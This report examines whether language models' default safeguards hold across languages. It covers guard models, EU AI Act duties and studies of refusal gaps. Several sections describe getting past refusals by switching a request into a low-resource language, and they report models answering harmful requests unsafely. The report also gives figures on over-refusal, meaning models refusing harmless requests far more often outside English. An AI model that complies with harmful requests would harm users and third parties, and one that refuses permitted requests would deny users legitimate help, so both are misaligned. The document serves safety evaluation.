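# Are the built-in safeguards of large language models enough for products used worldwide, and what do extra multilingual safety layers add?

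## The safeguards in a chatbot product and who controls them

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue and answer text. Training a leading model costs so much that only a few companies do it, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many other businesses pay to use these models in their own products, such as customer-service chatbots, tutors and search tools. This report calls a company that trains a model and offers it to others a *provider*, and a company that builds a product on the model and offers it to the public a *product company*.

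Providers train models to refuse harmful requests, but most published research on how to do this deals with English. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from the main computational-linguistics conferences and workshops. For 2024, they counted 118 safety papers on English alone and 35 that covered any other language. A company with customers in many countries therefore has to decide whether the model's built-in protection is enough in all of them or whether to add its own safeguards.

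### The path of one message

Suppose a bank in India runs its customer chatbot on a rented model, and a customer asks in Hindi how to get into a relative's account without the relative knowing. The bank has up to five places to stop harm.

The message first goes through an input guard model, if the bank has one. A *guard model* is a separate model, usually much smaller than the one that writes the answers, that labels a text as safe or unsafe. The bank decides what an "unsafe" label triggers, such as a block, a stock reply or a transfer to staff. Some platforms turn on a similar filter by default. Microsoft's *Default safety policies* for its Foundry platform describes filters that check both the user's message and the model's answer for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and also check the message for attempts to make the model ignore its rules. Fraud is not on that list, so the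 customer's question would probably get through in any language. OpenAI offers a free moderation model with thirteen categories, one of which covers advice on illicit acts. The main model writes its answer regardless of these labels, so the bank has to request them and act on them itself.

The next safeguard is the system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model reads before every conversation. The bank writes it, telling the model to discuss only the bank's services, reply in Hindi, and never help anyone with an account that isn't theirs. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends such instructions to constrain the topic and tone of answers, but they work only to the extent that the model follows them.

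Then the model itself may refuse. After its initial training on text, a model will continue almost any passage, harmful or not. In *safety tuning*, the provider trains it further on example conversations in which harmful requests are refused or redirected, and also scores its answers and adjusts it toward the ones that score well. The model then tends to refuse requests that resemble those in the training, but it contains no list of forbidden topics that someone could translate into Hindi. The provider controls this step, and a bank that rents the model over the internet cannot inspect or undo the tuning.

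An output guard model can check a finished answer before the customer sees it. But many chatbots show an answer word by word as the model writes it, and OpenAI's moderation scores arrive only once the answer is complete. A bank that wants the check to prevent harm rather than just record it has to make customers wait until the full answer has been checked.

The last safeguard is human review. In an ordinary support chat, nobody at the bank reads an answer before it goes out, and staff see a sample of conversations or the complaints afterwards. But Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review any personal investment recommendation or loan decision before it reaches or affects the individual.

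The provider also monitors requests from outside this path. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks* documentation, the company classifies requests to its GPT-5 model by risk. If a customer organisation repeatedly crosses the high thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. It withdraws access if the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days. This defends against sustained abuse but does little about a single bad answer to a user in Lucknow. Anthropic also runs real-time safeguards, which may block or limit some outputs.

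If the bank adds no system prompt, reviewer or guard model of its own, the chatbot has only the *default safeguards*, which are the safety tuning and any filters and monitoring that come with the model. These defaults depend on where the bank rents the model. One cloud company may supply it with a filter on both inputs and outputs, and another may supply the same model with an optional filter.

Every guard model makes two kinds of error. It can let harmful content through, which is a *miss*, or stop harmless content, which is a *false block*. According to OpenAI's documentation, a polite refusal can trigger a flag because it mentions the harmful thing being refused, which could lead to a false block.

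Language affects both errors. Many people type Hindi in Latin letters, with English words throughout. This is *code-mixing*, the use of two languages, or of one language in another's script, within one message. A filter trained on Hindi in its own script, Devanagari, may not recognise such messages. Yoruba has tens of millions of speakers in West Africa, but it is a *low-resource language*, meaning that little digital text exists to train on. One language can also need different treatment in different places, so companies use the term *locale* for a language as people use it in a particular place, such as Mandarin in Taiwan.

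### What providers tell their customers about languages

Providers publish a fair amount about how their models handle different languages, but most of it isn't about refusals. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page reports each model's score on Global-MMLU, a general knowledge test available in 42 languages, as a percentage of its English score. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.4% in Hindi and 98.5% in Yoruba, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 96.6% and 87.0%. A bank that picks the smaller model to save money therefore loses much more performance in Yoruba than in Hindi. These scores measure how well a model answers exam questions. They may give some indication of how well it understands a harmful request, but they don't measure how often it refuses one.

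Documentation for filters is more specific about language and less encouraging. In *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, distinguishes languages in which it has tuned and tested its filters from those in which it has only tested them. It warns that "Guardrails are ineffective with languages that aren't supported." Microsoft trained and tested its filters in English, German, Spanish, Japanese, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese, and cautions that quality might vary in other languages.

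| Component | Hindi | Hindi in Latin script | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, knowledge test, share of English score | 99.4% | no figure | 98.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, same test | 96.6% | no figure | 87.0% |
| Amazon content filters, Standard tier | tuned and tested | not listed | not listed |
| Amazon content filters, Classic tier | not listed | not listed | not listed |
| Amazon denied topics, Standard tier | tuned and tested | tested | not listed |
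| Microsoft content filters | not among the eight | not among the eight | not among the eight |

"Denied topics" are subjects that the product company describes and bans. They are a simple form of *custom policy*, which means rules that a product company writes for a guard model to apply. A bank on Amazon's Standard tier, for example, has a tested way to ban a topic in Latin-script Hindi, but Amazon lists no support for Latin-script Hindi in its general filter against hate or violence. Amazon's word filters, which block particular words, support only English, French and Spanish. Microsoft's version of a custom policy, called custom categories, works well "in English only".

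OpenAI is vaguer about the accuracy of its moderation model. According to its *Omni moderation information for developers*, the model is more accurate across forty languages than the previous one, but a product company can't work out from this how many Hindi messages the model gets wrong.

All of these companies leave the testing to their customers. Anthropic advises product companies to test the languages they need and to submit text in its native script, though a bank, for example, can hardly require that of the people who write to it. Microsoft says customers should do their own testing "in all cases", and Amazon strongly recommends it. OpenAI asks its customers to test their own products with hostile inputs, give users a way to report problems, and consider who their users are and what inputs they will produce. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers,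 also says that model and product need separate tests.

Anthropic's policy also requires a chatbot that talks to the public to disclose that it is an AI, at least at the start of each session or in the interface. People who receive personal advice on investments or taxes, or a decision on credit, must be told that AI was involved. The review requirement does not cover general explanations of how investing works. The customer must find out what the law requires in each country and follow it where it conflicts with Anthropic's requirements or adds to them.

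### How European law divides the responsibility

The European Union's AI Act is the most developed attempt to write this division of labour into law. Gupta (2026) explains in *The EU AI Act for the Downstream Provider* that the Act covers companies outside the Union when people inside it use the system's output. It would therefore apply to the bank if, say, the chatbot served Hindi speakers in Dublin.

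The Act separates a model from a system. A model becomes an AI system, the European Commission explains, once someone adds further components such as a user interface. The company that trains the model has one set of duties, and the company that turns it into a chatbot has another. (The Act's wording can confuse, since it calls both of them providers, one of a "general-purpose AI model" and the other of an "AI system".)

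*Article 53*, in the European Commission's official text, requires the model's provider to give companies that build on the model enough documentation for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations". *Annex XII* sets the minimum contents, which are the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable use policy, the size and architecture, input and output formats, the licence, the tools for integration, and information on the data for training and testing. The list doesn't include supported languages or refusal rates. The provider must keep the results of its evaluations in a separate file and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. A product company could argue that weak refusals in Hindi are a "limitation" it needs to understand, with some support from the general wording of Article 53 but none from the minimum list.

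A bank that builds on a freely downloadable model may not get even this much. Article 53 exempts providers of open-source models from the documentation duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers of models in that class must also test them adversarially and reduce systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Under the same guidance, a company that trains a model further, for example to improve its refusals in Hindi, takes on a model provider's duties only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

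The product company's duties depend on what the chatbot does. If it answers questions about opening hours and card fees, the main duty is to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. An amending law of July 2026 postponed several of the Act's deadlines, but not the one for this duty, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. If the chatbot assesses people's creditworthiness, it counts as high-risk and must meet much heavier requirements from 2 December 2027, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) reports. For high-risk systems, but not for ordinary support chatbots, Article 25(4) of the Act, which the German data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces, also requires the product company and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the product company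 needs in order to comply. A bank could use that agreement to ask for test results in Hindi.

The Commission has been able to fine model providers only since 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. These provisions don't set a level of safety that an ordinary chatbot must reach in a given language. Banking, consumer and speech laws, which differ by country, may set one.

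### Three meanings of "suffices"

People who disagree about default safeguards often judge them by different standards. The three standards here all involve the *unsafe answer rate*, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully, but they use it differently or also consider other things.

*Parity with English* requires that the unsafe answer rate in a language be at most slightly higher than in English. It is a standard of fairness between users.

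*A fixed risk ceiling* requires the risk in each market to stay below a preset level, whatever the English figure is. Risk here includes how often people make harmful requests, how often the model complies, and how bad the consequences are.

*Local compliance* requires that the product keep to the law of the place and to the company's own policy there.

An invented example shows how a model can meet one of these standards and fail another. Model A answers 3% of harmful test requests harmfully in both English and Hindi, so it achieves parity but exceeds the bank's 1% ceiling. Model B does so for 0.2% in English and 0.8% in Hindi, so it fails on parity but stays under the ceiling. Anyone choosing for the Hindi-speaking customers would take Model B, which suggests that parity alone is a poor guide for a buyer, even if the lack of it is a reason to complain to the provider. Suppose also that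 the country forbids chatbots to recommend savings schemes that its financial regulator has not registered. If Model B recommends one, the recommendation breaks the law, even though a general test of harmful requests would not count it as unsafe.

A product has to meet its safety limit in each market separately, and an average can hide a market where it doesn't. Yong and colleagues show this with older harmlessness scores in ten languages. An early version of ChatGPT had the best average, 85.56 out of 100, but scored 62.6 in Bengali. Google's PaLM 2 averaged 82.17 and never fell below 70.1. Both models are long out of date, so these scores illustrate the problem with averages but don't measure current models.

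### The argument for adding safeguards, and the case against

The argument that default safeguards are not enough runs as follows.

1. Refusals hold unevenly across languages, so the same harmful request is more likely to succeed in some markets than in others.
2. Some harms are local. They arise from the law, politics, customs or institutions of a particular place, and general safety tuning does not cover them.
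3. Added layers, such as guard models and custom policies, prevent more harm than they cause through false blocks, delay and expense.
4. The product company can check, in its own languages and markets, that they do.

Therefore a product company that serves many countries should add such layers and not rely on the defaults.

A model that refuses unevenly across languages fails on parity, but it breaks a risk ceiling only if its safeguards are weak enough in the weaker languages. Local harms bear mainly on compliance, and they would remain even if refusals were equal across languages. Either uneven refusals or local harms could show that the built-in safeguards fall short, but neither shows that another filter is the remedy, so the argument also needs the claim about costs. A company that cannot check its filter in Hindi also cannot know whether it protects users who write in that language.

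Some of the evidence that models refuse unevenly across languages is indirect. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 top-ranking models whose makers had published a system report. Twenty of the models had wide multilingual support, but only five of the reports described safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. A provider may do such work without reporting it, and the survey is from 2025, several generations of models ago, so its findings are a reason to measure refusals directly.

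The opposing case begins with those measurements. Its defenders argue that newer models refuse well in most large languages, and that a model that understands Hindi nearly as well as English should rarely misunderstand what a Hindi speaker is asking for. Anthropic's knowledge scores are consistent with that view but don't prove it. A guard model may also be worse at Hindi than the model it guards. Microsoft's filters, for example, were not specifically trained on Hindi. The only dated version of the moderation model on OpenAI's *omni-moderation-latest* page is from September 2024, but the company's example code pairs it with GPT-6.2 Astra, a model from late 2026. It isn't clear that using an older, smaller model to screen a newer, larger one is an improvement.

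An input guard model can also block harmless messages. Suppose the bank receives two million Hindi messages a month and one in a thousand is harmful. Model B, at 0.8%, would answer 16 of those 2,000 requests harmfully. A guard model that wrongly stops 1% of harmless messages would block nearly 20,000 of them to prevent at most 16 harmful answers. Some of the blocked messages would come from fraud victims describing what had happened to them. These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. With Model A, the guard could prevent 60 harmful answers, and if the harm is a suicide, preventing even 16 may justify blocking many harmless messages. The bank can also reduce the harm from false blocks by sending flagged messages to staff. OpenAI advises treating its scores as signals, not as automatic blocking decisions.

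The case against extra safety layers is weakest for local harms, since a model can't be expected to refuse something its provider didn't know was forbidden. Its defenders can reply that the bank could, at almost no cost, write the rule about unregistered savings schemes into the system prompt and have a capable model apply it, without adding a second model.

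## How well models refuse harmful requests outside English

The argument for extra safeguards starts from the premise that models refuse harmful requests more reliably in some languages than in others. Most tests have found such a gap, especially for small models and low-resource languages, but its size depends heavily on the model. Some models refuse less reliably in English than in any other language, and the strongest models showed no gap in a 2026 test that covered four languages.

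### From GPT-4 in 2023 to later models

Yong, Menghini and Bach found in 2023 that GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of a set of harmful requests in English, but that using low-resource languages could raise the figure to 79% (cited in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, 2026).

That finding concerned people who switch languages on purpose to get round a refusal. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also considered people who have no such plan. If a model's refusals are weaker in Bengali, someone who simply speaks Bengali can receive a harmful answer without trying to get round the safeguards. In a preliminary test, the average unsafe answer rate rose from about 11% to 55% as the amount of digital text in a language fell. In the main test, of ChatGPT and GPT-4, prompts in low-resource languages drew harmful answers about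 three times as often as those in high-resource ones, even without hostile intent. Unintentional exposure is the more common case for a bank, since nearly all of its customers want help with their accounts.

Later research has mostly found the same pattern. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, reports that studies consistently find models more vulnerable in low-resource languages. In one of those studies, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri tested twelve Indian languages and found that safety declined steadily as a language's resources decreased.

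Some of the newer gaps between English and other languages are much smaller than those of 2023. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on 75 harmful requests, each in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3%) in the other languages. The rates ran from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali, with Hindi and Yoruba in between. The paper suggests that two more years of multilingual safety training explain the fall from GPT-4's 79%. That may be right, but the two models are different and faced different requests, so the difference between the figures doesn't measure the effect of training. The test was also small. A model that gave unsafe answers to 1% of such requests in English would have almost an even chance of giving none in 75.

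### Ten languages and 61 configurations

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, collected far more data, about 1.9 million answers. They used MultiJail, Deng and colleagues' test set of 315 English requests with translations into Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models from five families, most of them at four levels of randomness in word choice, for a total of 61 configurations. They sent every request to each configuration ten times in each language, because a model that refuses a request once may comply the next time. Models switched between refusing and complying more often in low-resource languages, so testing each request only once is riskier in Swahili than in English.

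OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's answers. An answer counted as safe if it was a refusal or gave only general information that nobody could act on. A refusal that still included some useful detail counted as unsafe.

| Model family | Models in the test | Unsafe answer rate, safest to least safe configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3–4.4% |
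| DeepSeek | deepseek-chat | 2.9–3.0% |
| GPT | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano | 4.2–6.6% |
| Gemini | six Flash and Flash-Lite models, from 2.0 to 3 | 3.5–11.8% |
| Grok | four Grok 4 and 4.1 Fast models, with and without reasoning | 5.3–28.1% |

These rates are averages over all ten languages. The models are the small, fast versions that providers sell cheaply. A bank with two million messages a month might well choose one of them, but the results don't show how the same providers' best models behave.

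Small differences in the table mean little because they depend on the judge. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 regraded a sample of the answers, the unsafe answer rate of one GPT-4o mini configuration rose from 6.6% to 9.7%, a larger change than the whole spread within the Claude family. The least safe Grok configuration rose from 28.8% to 32.7%, so Grok's position at the bottom doesn't depend on the judge. Two of the paper's authors also checked 300 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2's safety ratings in 93% and 97% of cases.

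### Models that are least safe in English

English does not always have the best safeguards. Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave unsafe answers more often in English than in any of the other nine languages. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. GPT models, however, often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

English came last in 22 of the 61 configurations. If language made no difference, it would come last in about one in ten by chance, or six. But configurations of the same model behave alike, so these 22 results aren't independent. When Zhang and colleagues counted each model once, English came last for six of the 16.

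The effect is clearest in Grok's models, which answered 22.0% of the requests unsafely in English, compared with 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Most of the difference comes from the versions that answer without reasoning first, which gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of requests in English and 18.8% in Bengali. The rates for the reasoning versions were 10.0% and 6.8%.

Grok gave unsafe answers more often in English than in three low-resource languages, including Bengali and Javanese, and failure to understand the requests explains very little of that gap. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to look for replies in which the model asked for a translation, answered in an unrelated language or missed the topic. It found these signs in 2.2% of Grok's answers in the three languages, with the highest share, about 4%, in Javanese. Leaving these answers out raised the Javanese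 unsafe answer rate from 15.4% to 16.1%, and the English rate was still at least six points higher than that of any of the three languages. The researchers also read 300 pairs of requests and answers from models that did worst in English, and found that the English answers complied in detail while the low-resource ones refused briefly.

On a second test set, XSafety, 22 configurations were again least safe in English, this time out of 53. Eight GPT configurations joined the group and eight Grok configurations left it. The reversal therefore isn't limited to one set of questions, but which models show it seems to depend on the questions used. Zhang and colleagues have no explanation of how it arises inside the models.

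The first premise is therefore only partly right. Safeguards are uneven across languages, but they aren't always worse outside English. Grok's Bengali answers also easily meet the parity standard, even though one in eight is unsafe.

### Separating the model, the language and the request

An unsafe answer in Swahili could come from a model that refuses badly in general, a model that is weak in Swahili, or a request that would be hard to refuse in any language. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a method from exam statistics called item response theory, which estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. Here the model is the student and a safe answer is a correct one. The probability of a safe answer is

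P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The terms mean the following:

- θ (theta) is the model's general safety. A higher value makes safe answers more likely.
- δ (delta) is the change in that model's safety in a particular language. A negative value means the model is less safe there than in English.
- β (beta) is the difficulty of the request in English, meaning how hard it is to get a safe answer to it.
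- γ (gamma) is the difficulty that the language adds for every model and every request.
- τ (tau) is the extra difficulty of this one request in this one language, after allowing for everything else.
- α (alpha) measures how sharply the request distinguishes safer models from less safe ones.
- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 when x is zero and approaches 1 as x grows.

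English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero there.

Suppose a model has θ = 3 and a request has β = 0 and α = 1. In English, the probability of a safe answer is σ(3), or 0.95, so the unsafe answer rate is 5%. In another language, suppose the model is slightly weaker (δ = −0.3) and the language slightly harder (γ = 0.3). The sum inside the brackets falls to 2.4, and the unsafe answer rate rises to 8%. If this request is also harder to answer safely in that language (τ = 1.5), the sum falls to 0.9 and the rate rises to 29%.

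An average can hide such a request. Suppose a bank tests 100 similar requests in that language, and five have a special gap of τ = 1.5 while the rest have none (τ = 0). The overall unsafe answer rate would be a little over 9%, only about one point higher than with no special gaps. If those five requests are about getting into a relative's bank account, the bank has a serious problem that barely changes the overall rate.

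The real data contain many gaps of this kind. In Javanese, 44% of requests were harder to answer safely, compared with English, than the general effect of the language would explain. The share was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. These are shares of 275 requests, because Zhang and colleagues set 40 others aside to fix the scale. If models answer every request less safely in Swahili, the data alone can't show whether this comes from the language in general (γ) or from effects specific to each request (τ). They therefore picked the 40 requests whose results were most alike across languages and assumed that τ was close to zero for those.

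They also tested this procedure on simulated data, where they knew which requests had gaps. When the mixture of gaps was like the one in the real results, the procedure did much better than choosing at random, though up to 27% of the 40 choices were wrong. In the worst case, where half of all requests had gaps in the same direction, it did worse than random. Individual values of τ are therefore rough estimates.

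The formula's predictions are a stronger argument for it. Zhang and colleagues hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them from the rest. They scored each method by the chance that it would rank a safe result above an unsafe one, so that 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect:

| Information used for the prediction | Score |
|---|---|
| Language only | 0.529 |
| Model only | 0.701 |
| Model and language | 0.711 |
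| Request and language | 0.894 |
| The formula without τ | 0.887 |
| The full formula | 0.939 |

Knowing only the language hardly helps, and adding it to the model improves the score by only 0.01. This is presumably partly because model families differ in opposite directions, with Grok worse in English and many GPT models worse in Swahili. But the table also shows that, in these ten languages, the content of a request matters far more than its language. This supports the view that the worry about language is overdone, at least for averages.

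Even with the formula, a company still needs to test its product in each language. When Zhang and colleagues hid all the results for one language, the formula still scored 0.875, because models and requests behave somewhat alike across languages. But the language-specific term τ contributed nothing, since it can't be estimated without trying requests in that language. A bank could use tests in other languages to make a fair guess at a model's general safety in a new market, but those tests wouldn't show which particular requests go wrong there.

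### Faults in the test set

MultiJail dates from 2023 and anyone can download it. Providers may since have used its requests, or very similar ones, in safety training. If so, the low rates of unsafe answers for Claude and DeepSeek partly reflect that training, and new requests might produce more unsafe answers.

Some of the test requests aren't harmful, such as a question about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card details. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English requests, or 14%, as harmless or open to a harmless reading. Models get no credit for sensibly helping with these requests, and refusing them makes a model look safer than it is.

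The translations have problems too. Native speakers rated all 945 of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali versions and found notable faults in 11%, including 40 that were poor or unintelligible. In one Bengali translation, a question about stealing a car became one about warming up a car, so a model that helpfully answers it may be counted as having given a harmful answer. The car theft request accounts for seven of the study's 15 largest gaps, across seven languages. It also helps put theft at the top of Zhang and colleagues' ranking of kinds of harm by gap size, so that ranking needs some caution.

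Bad translations tended to make models look less safe outside English. τ averaged 0.58 for poorly translated requests and 0.13 for well translated ones. Translation quality explains some of the most extreme cases, but it accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ, so it does not explain the gaps between English and other languages in general.

Even a perfectly translated request may not fit another culture. Native speakers reviewed 30 flawlessly translated requests with very large gaps between languages, and judged that 12 depended on ideas foreign to the culture or sounded less threatening in it. Several mentioned American institutions such as the FBI, and a Bengali speaker with harmful intentions would probably ask about something else. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) instead built a Hausa test set around threats that occur in West Africa, including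 local kinds of online fraud. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that requests adapted to a locale exposed failures in open models that translated requests had missed. A test like MultiJail can therefore exaggerate some failures and overlook others, and no single adjustment can correct for both.

### Much higher rates in 78 low-resource languages

In *Global Security Blind Spots*, Migone (2026) reports much worse results than Zhang and colleagues. Across ten widely used models and 78 low-resource languages, requests that had received a safe answer in English received an unsafe one at mean rates ranging from 21.9% to 44.4%.

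The choice of languages probably explains much of the difference. Only three of Zhang's ten languages are low-resource (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese), and each has many millions of speakers. Migone found the risk concentrated in certain language families.

The two studies also calculate different things. Migone leaves out every request that the model had already answered unsafely in English. That is a reasonable way to measure how often a change of language gets round an English refusal, but it can't show whether a model is safer in English overall. Suppose a model answers 100 out of 1,000 requests unsafely in English and 100 in another language, but mostly different ones. Of the 900 requests it answered safely in English, about 90 would be unsafe in the other language. The failure rate would be 10% in that language and, by construction, zero in English, even though the model is equally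 safe in both. The 90 requests that failed only in English would be left out, so a reversal like Grok's could never appear.

This affects how to interpret the gap more than how high the figures are. In the example, the model does answer 10% of requests unsafely in the other language, and if its true rate were 3%, Migone's calculation would give about 3%. Rates above 20% need another explanation, such as weaker refusals or faults in the translations. Migone acknowledges that the ranking of languages partly reflects how badly translation failed in each. Differences between models in that ranking remained after every correction for this, so translation faults don't fully explain the results. But nine of the ten models changed places depending on which of three methods Migone used to calculate the rate, so a product company can't use the study to choose between models.

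Migone also has a commercial interest, because Welo Data, which sells multilingual evaluation, lists Migone as its vice president of research and innovation (Welo Data, 2026). The company's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), which reports a test with the same number of models and languages, ends by offering to evaluate the reader's model. It puts the increase over English at up to 25 percentage points, but at only 6 to 9 points for one group of models. These numbers may be right, but a company deciding whether to pay for testing should want them confirmed by someone who doesn't sell it.

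### West African languages and models that don't understand

MultiJail covers only one African language, Swahili. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa, which each have tens of millions of native speakers, and in Igala, which has about two million. The model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala.

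The design of the test could have produced much of this gap, so it is unclear how much comes from the language itself. Faruna used only 14 requests per language, so a single answer moves the rate by about seven percentage points. A program identified refusals mainly by searching for English phrases such as "I cannot", so it could count a clear refusal in Yoruba as compliance. The English requests were also blunt, while those in other languages came with a cultural setting that could make them seem more innocent.

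Faruna's published values for the summary measure also don't match its definition, 1 − R_L/R_EN, where R_L is the refusal rate in a given language and R_EN is the rate in English. For Igala, the definition gives 1 − 0.35/0.90, or 0.61, but the paper reports 0.55. The values for all four languages instead match a simple subtraction, R_EN − R_L, which for Igala is 0.90 − 0.35.

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compared six models and found no common pattern. GPT-4o mini's unsafe answer rate rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. The rates for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B were each 15 points higher in Nigerian Pidgin than in English. But for Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older relative of the model Faruna tested, the rate was seven points lower in Yoruba than in English and about the same in Pidgin. It would be surprising if Google's models had gone from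 no gap in Yoruba refusals to a 35-point gap, which is another reason to distrust the size of Faruna's figures.

Another model in that comparison, Aya 101, had an unsafe answer rate 35 points lower in Yoruba than in English. The paper warns against taking such a result as safety without checking whether the model dealt with the request at all. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) shows why this check is needed. Before the study's Hausa training, its model couldn't write much useful Hausa, but it refused all 500 harmful requests in the language. An LLM judge rated 96.2% of the refusals as low quality, and the model also failed to help with 74.4% of harmless requests.

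The same problem occurs in much more widely spoken languages when the model is small. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined harmless answers from four small models that had to reply in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals, while 51.5% were failures to handle the language. Grok, by contrast, rarely misunderstood even Javanese. A low rate of unsafe answers is therefore better evidence of safety when the model clearly knows the language. Protection that comes from poor command of a language such as Hausa is also likely to disappear as soon as the provider improves the model's ability in it.

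That paper also tested models as agents, which can use tools such as a web browser. Across ten models, harmful requests led to tool use 46.9% of the time in English and 67.4% in six other languages. A bank whose chatbot looks things up or carries out transactions would therefore need to test those steps in Hindi too, not only the final reply.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model can also be worse for users in another language because it refuses too many harmless requests, which researchers call *over-refusal*. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports tests of two small open models in English and 11 other languages, with 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that resemble them.

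Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of the harmful requests in English, but only 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish. The other model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, refused harmful requests about equally often in every language. But it refused 6.4% of the harmless requests in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages, so speakers of some languages would get nearly four times as many needless refusals as English speakers. This gap would not show up in a test that counted only unsafe answers.

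An input guard model can't fix over-refusal, because it can only block more messages. If over-refusal is a chatbot's main fault in a language, adding a guard model will probably make the service worse.

### The strongest models and the providers' own figures

Most of the models in these tests are small, old or both. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) includes larger and newer ones. It gives 14 models the same 670 requests in each of four languages, including English, and scores their safety from 0 to 1. The table shows seven of the 14. The published comparison is between English and all four languages combined, which makes gaps look smaller because English is counted on both sides. The last column leaves English out of the combined score.

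| Model | English | All four languages | The three others, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had practically no failures in 2,680 requests, which is the best evidence that default safeguards now hold across languages. A harder test might still show a gap between English and other languages, since both models had almost no room to improve on this one. The test also covered only four languages, far fewer than a worldwide product would need. But a company that uses models of this quality in widely spoken languages has little reason to assume a large gap without evidence of one.

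The table also shows that safety varies more between models than between languages. The largest gap between English and the other languages is 0.16, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the best and worst models differ by 0.80 in English. Switching from Mistral Large to GPT-5.5 would improve safety in every language far more than bringing Mistral's other languages up to the level of its English.

Published rates for current models in each language would remove much of this guesswork. Anthropic's Transparency Hub summaries of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, from October 2026, report both refusals and over-refusals. Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful requests about elections and refused only one of 300 legitimate ones. As a coding agent, it refused 84.3% of harmful requests, up from 66.6% for Haiku 4.5, the newer of the two Claude models that Zhang and colleagues tested. A change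 that large between versions is a good reason not to apply Zhang and colleagues' rates to current models. But the summaries don't break any of these figures down by language, and they refer readers to the full system cards for further results. A bank can't learn from the summaries how often Haiku 5.5 refuses harmful requests in Hindi, or how often it refuses harmless ones.

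## Why refusals carry over unevenly between languages, and what further training can do

The gap between English and other languages seems to open during safety tuning. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Shen and colleagues on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Before safety tuning, the model gave harmful answers at similar rates in high-resource languages (77.4%) and low-resource ones (80.4%). The same tuning lowered the rate by 42 percentage points, to 35.6%, in high-resource languages, but by only 23 points, to 57.0%, in low-resource ones.

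### Thin text, few examples and unreliable scores

English made up about 93% of the training text of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, according to Lucas and colleagues. A model trained on little Hausa may still pick up some of the language, but most of the refusal examples used in safety tuning are in English, and they protect a Hausa speaker only if the model has learned to treat a Hausa request much like its English equivalent. Models also tend to break scripts that were rare in their training text into many tiny *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that they process. Providers charge by the token, so the same conversation can cost up to 5.6 times as much in some non-Latin scripts.

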